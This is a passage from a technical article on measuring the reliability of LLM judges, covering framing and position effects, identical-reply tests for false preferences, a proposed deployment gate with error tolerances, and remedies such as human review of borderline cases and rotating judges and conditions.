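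Zhu also criticises the rule used by Choi and colleagues, who accept a judge if its reliability exceeds 0.7 and write that a low value suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". They define reliability as the variance of the samples' estimated quality divided by the sum of that variance and the estimation error. This ratio also falls when the samples are similar in quality, and varying the prompt, as Choi and colleagues do, doesn't prevent that.

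The critique doesn't make the coefficients wrong, and a developer can answer it in three ways. They can vary the framing, order, tone and wording, as in the constructed study, so that the judge's reactions to them have their own variance components. They can report the absolute error in points next to Φ, so that readers don't mistake a change in the replies for a change in the judge. They can also check the verdicts against known answers, which can reveal errors that the judge makes under every condition, such as the preference for long texts that Kishore's coefficients did not show.

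The known answers were much more informative about Zhu's judge than KR-20 was. The judge credited responses with 10.4% of the claims they lacked but overlooked only 0.1% of those they contained, so its errors were almost all on the lenient side. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a developer could rewrite those five. The study used only one judge and 13 questions, and the claims appeared word for word in the responses, so these error rates may not apply elsewhere, but the argument about the coefficients doesn't depend on them.

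### Identical replies as a test

A developer can check for one kind of error without human labels by giving the judge two identical replies, since any verdict other than a tie is wrong. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) call these false preferences "dark current", after the current that flows in a light sensor even in darkness. They require strong evidence that the judge prefers one of the identical replies less than 5% of the time.

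A judge that always calls a tie would pass this test, so Usami and colleagues add a second one, using pairs in which a benchmark labels one reply as better. The judge has to choose that reply at least 75% of the time, and ties count as failures. Both tests use 95% confidence bounds instead of the observed rates. The table shows results for the same 102 tasks under two rubrics, one of which required stronger grounds for preferring a reply.

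| Judge | Rubric | False preferences (upper bound) | Better reply chosen (lower bound) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0% (2.9%) | 82.4% (77.9%) | passes both |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0% (2.9%) | 58.8% (53.9%) | misses the second |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0% (2.9%) | 87.3% (83.3%) | passes both |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0% (2.9%) | 79.4% (74.5%) | misses the second |
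| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 2.0% (6.0%) | 89.2% (85.3%) | misses the first |

The strict rubric made Qwen2.5 call a tie in 67 of the 204 comparisons where one reply was better, while the neutral rubric led to only one such tie. The two rubrics would look equally good in a test that used only identical replies. For gpt-oss-120b, the observed rate of 2% is below the limit, but with only 102 tasks the true rate could be as high as 6%, so the results don't establish whether the judge meets the limit.

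A judge can pass both tests overall and still do poorly on one type of task. In a larger run with 485 tasks, another Qwen model passed both tests under both rubrics, but on tasks about following precise instructions, it chose the better reply in only 58 of 154 comparisons with the strict rubric. Usami and colleagues describe their limits of 5% and 75% as working rules, so other developers would need to set their own.

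These tests don't measure framing sensitivity because they present both replies with the same framing. A developer could adapt the first test by labelling one copy as an expert's and the other as an AI's, then swapping the positions of the labelled copies. A preference that follows the label is a framing effect, while one that stays with the same position is position bias. This test can reveal framing sensitivity but can't rule it out, because a judge that ties on every identical pair may still respond to labels when two replies differ slightly.

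### A deployment gate

A deployment gate is a set of conditions that a judge has to meet before anyone uses its scores to make decisions. Testing organisations have precedents for this. *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice* (Rotou and Rupp, 2020) describes how to assess the "deployability" of scoring software in light of its purpose, the test's design and the quality of the human scores. The following gate combines such practices with the methods in the constructed study, and is not an established standard.

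1. Set the error tolerance, based on the decision and the cost of each kind of mistake.
2. Run a pilot that crosses the framings, orders and tones the judge will meet, with replies like those it will score.
3. Limit how far each condition may shift the average score from the control, and how far it may shift single replies beyond that average.
4. Compare the tolerance with the unfavourable end of the confidence interval, which is the lower bound for Φ or accuracy and the upper bound for an error.
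5. Check accuracy against human scores or known labels, separately for each framing.
6. Repeat the tests whenever the judge changes.

The developer sets the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterward they may be tempted to choose a limit that the judge meets. Suppose the developer in the constructed study decides that a reply 0.3 points above the pass mark should fail at most 10% of the time. In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average, so the standard error can be at most 0.3 / 1.28 = 0.23 points.

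The design with two framings, two turn orders and two tones gives 0.36, which is above this limit. Scoring each reply once under all 24 combinations lowers the figure to 0.28, which is still too high. If the developer will always use both turn orders, turn order is a fixed facet, and the figure for the same 24 calls per reply falls to 0.23, just within the limit.

The developer might limit the effect of each condition to 0.15 standard deviations, a threshold borrowed from essay scoring. The standard deviation of a single score is √0.94 = 0.97, so no condition should shift the average by more than about 0.15 points. The difference of 0.14 points between the two positions is just acceptable. If the AI framing lowers scores by 0.45 points, it fails because the shift is about three times the limit.

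Developers should set a separate limit for the reply-by-framing interaction. Its variance component is 0.09, so the change in a reply's score between two framings varies around the average shift with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.09) = 0.42 points. For about 24% of replies, the change would differ from the average shift by more than half a point in either direction. A developer who can tolerate that for only 5% of replies should not use the judge where the framing varies.

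Confidence bounds make the gate much stricter. At the upper bound of the framing component, 0.70, the standard error for all 24 combinations is 0.46, not 0.23, and the reply at 3.8 fails 26% of the time. The developer then has to test more framings or claim reliability only for the ones in the pilot. (The tone component, estimated from only three values, is also uncertain.)

To show with 95% confidence that a judge is wrong less than 5% of the time, a developer needs at least 59 labelled replies if the judge gets all of them right, 93 if it makes one mistake and 124 if two. These numbers assume that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when several replies answer the same question, so Zhu calculated intervals by resampling whole questions. The developer also needs enough labelled replies for each framing, because a judge that is accurate without a source label could be inaccurate with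 one.

This check should also include unusable outputs. At a pass mark of five criteria, Zhu's judge made the right decision for 92.8% of the responses it scored. This falls to 79.5% if every unusable output counts as a wrong decision, and to 85.2% if each counts as a rejection. The developer should choose the rule that matches what the deployed system will do with unusable outputs. Usami and colleagues stop evaluating any judge with more than 1% invalid outputs. One judge exceeded that limit because it wrapped 211 of its 612 answers in formatting marks, which a developer could probably fix.

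Usami and colleagues treat a judge as new, and therefore due for re-testing, if the model, prompt template, rubric, decoding settings, output parser or serving software changes. Rescoring a few stored replies, as in *LLM Judges as Raters*, is enough for a quick check. A large shift in scores is a reason to repeat the whole pilot, because the judge's reactions to framing may also have changed.

### What to do when a judge fails

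The best remedy depends on which part of the gate the judge failed. If a framing causes the problem and the developer controls the prompt, the simplest remedy is to remove it. In the constructed study, suppose the developer always uses the no-source framing and the neutral request, and scores each reply once in each position. Only run-to-run error remains, with a variance of 0.06 / 2 = 0.03 and a standard error of 0.17. A reply 0.3 points above the mark on this narrower universe score fails about 4% of the time. These two calls do better than 24 calls that average over the source labels. The upper bound on the run error also meets the tolerance, because the pilot estimated that error from many scores.

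This works only if labels can't get in another way, such as when a user writes "my doctor approved this" in the text under review. It also doesn't show whether scores under the chosen prompt are right, so the accuracy check becomes more important.

If the framing has to stay and it shifts all scores by the same amount, the developer can correct the scores for that shift. If the framing interacts with other factors, so that its effect varies, the developer can average over more conditions or send uncertain cases to people, as Texas does with low-confidence scores.

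Human review can remove most of the errors if reviewers focus on replies near the pass mark. With eight calls per reply, the constructed judge misclassifies about 23 of the 200 replies. If people decided every case in which the judge's average is within one standard error of the pass mark (3.14 to 3.86), they would review about 56 replies, and only about five of the others would be misclassified. This assumes that the reviewers are always right, and the review would miss a reply whose score is far off because the judge has a consistent bias.

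A developer who only needs a system's average score has a cheaper option. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) assigns several judges to test items in rotation, so that each judge scores an equal share. In its test, five models answered 80 two-turn questions and also served as the judges. The choice of judge mattered a great deal. Qwen tied for first place when it was the judge but came last when the full panel judged. The table shows how often each method, using five judge calls per question, put a different model in first place than the full panel did.

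| Method | Wrong model in first place |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 32.8% |
| All five judges on one answer per question | 27.2% |
| Five answers per question, judges in rotation | 20.0% |

Rotation does better than random assignment because it gives every judge the same weight, so differences in average severity cancel exactly. It also does better than having all five judges score one answer, because it covers more of the variation between a model's answers.

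A developer can rotate framings, orders and tones across replies. If the conditions rotate evenly over the 200 replies in the constructed study, the standard error of the average falls from 0.29 to 0.17, with no extra calls to the judge. It falls further, to 0.07, if the tested conditions are the only ones of interest. The developer should shuffle the replies first, or the rotation could line up with a pattern in the data, such as every fourth question being about medicine.

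Rotation is the wrong choice for ranking single replies, though, because a good reply may be judged under the severe framing and a worse one under the lenient framing. Rotation raises the error variance for the ranking from 0.26 to 0.34 and lowers the reliability from 0.70 to 0.64. Developers who compare systems should also judge each system under the same conditions on the same questions.

Zhu and colleagues point out that rotation cancels only each judge's average deviation from the panel. It doesn't remove a judge's reactions to particular items or a bias the whole panel shares. Rotating framings has the same limits.
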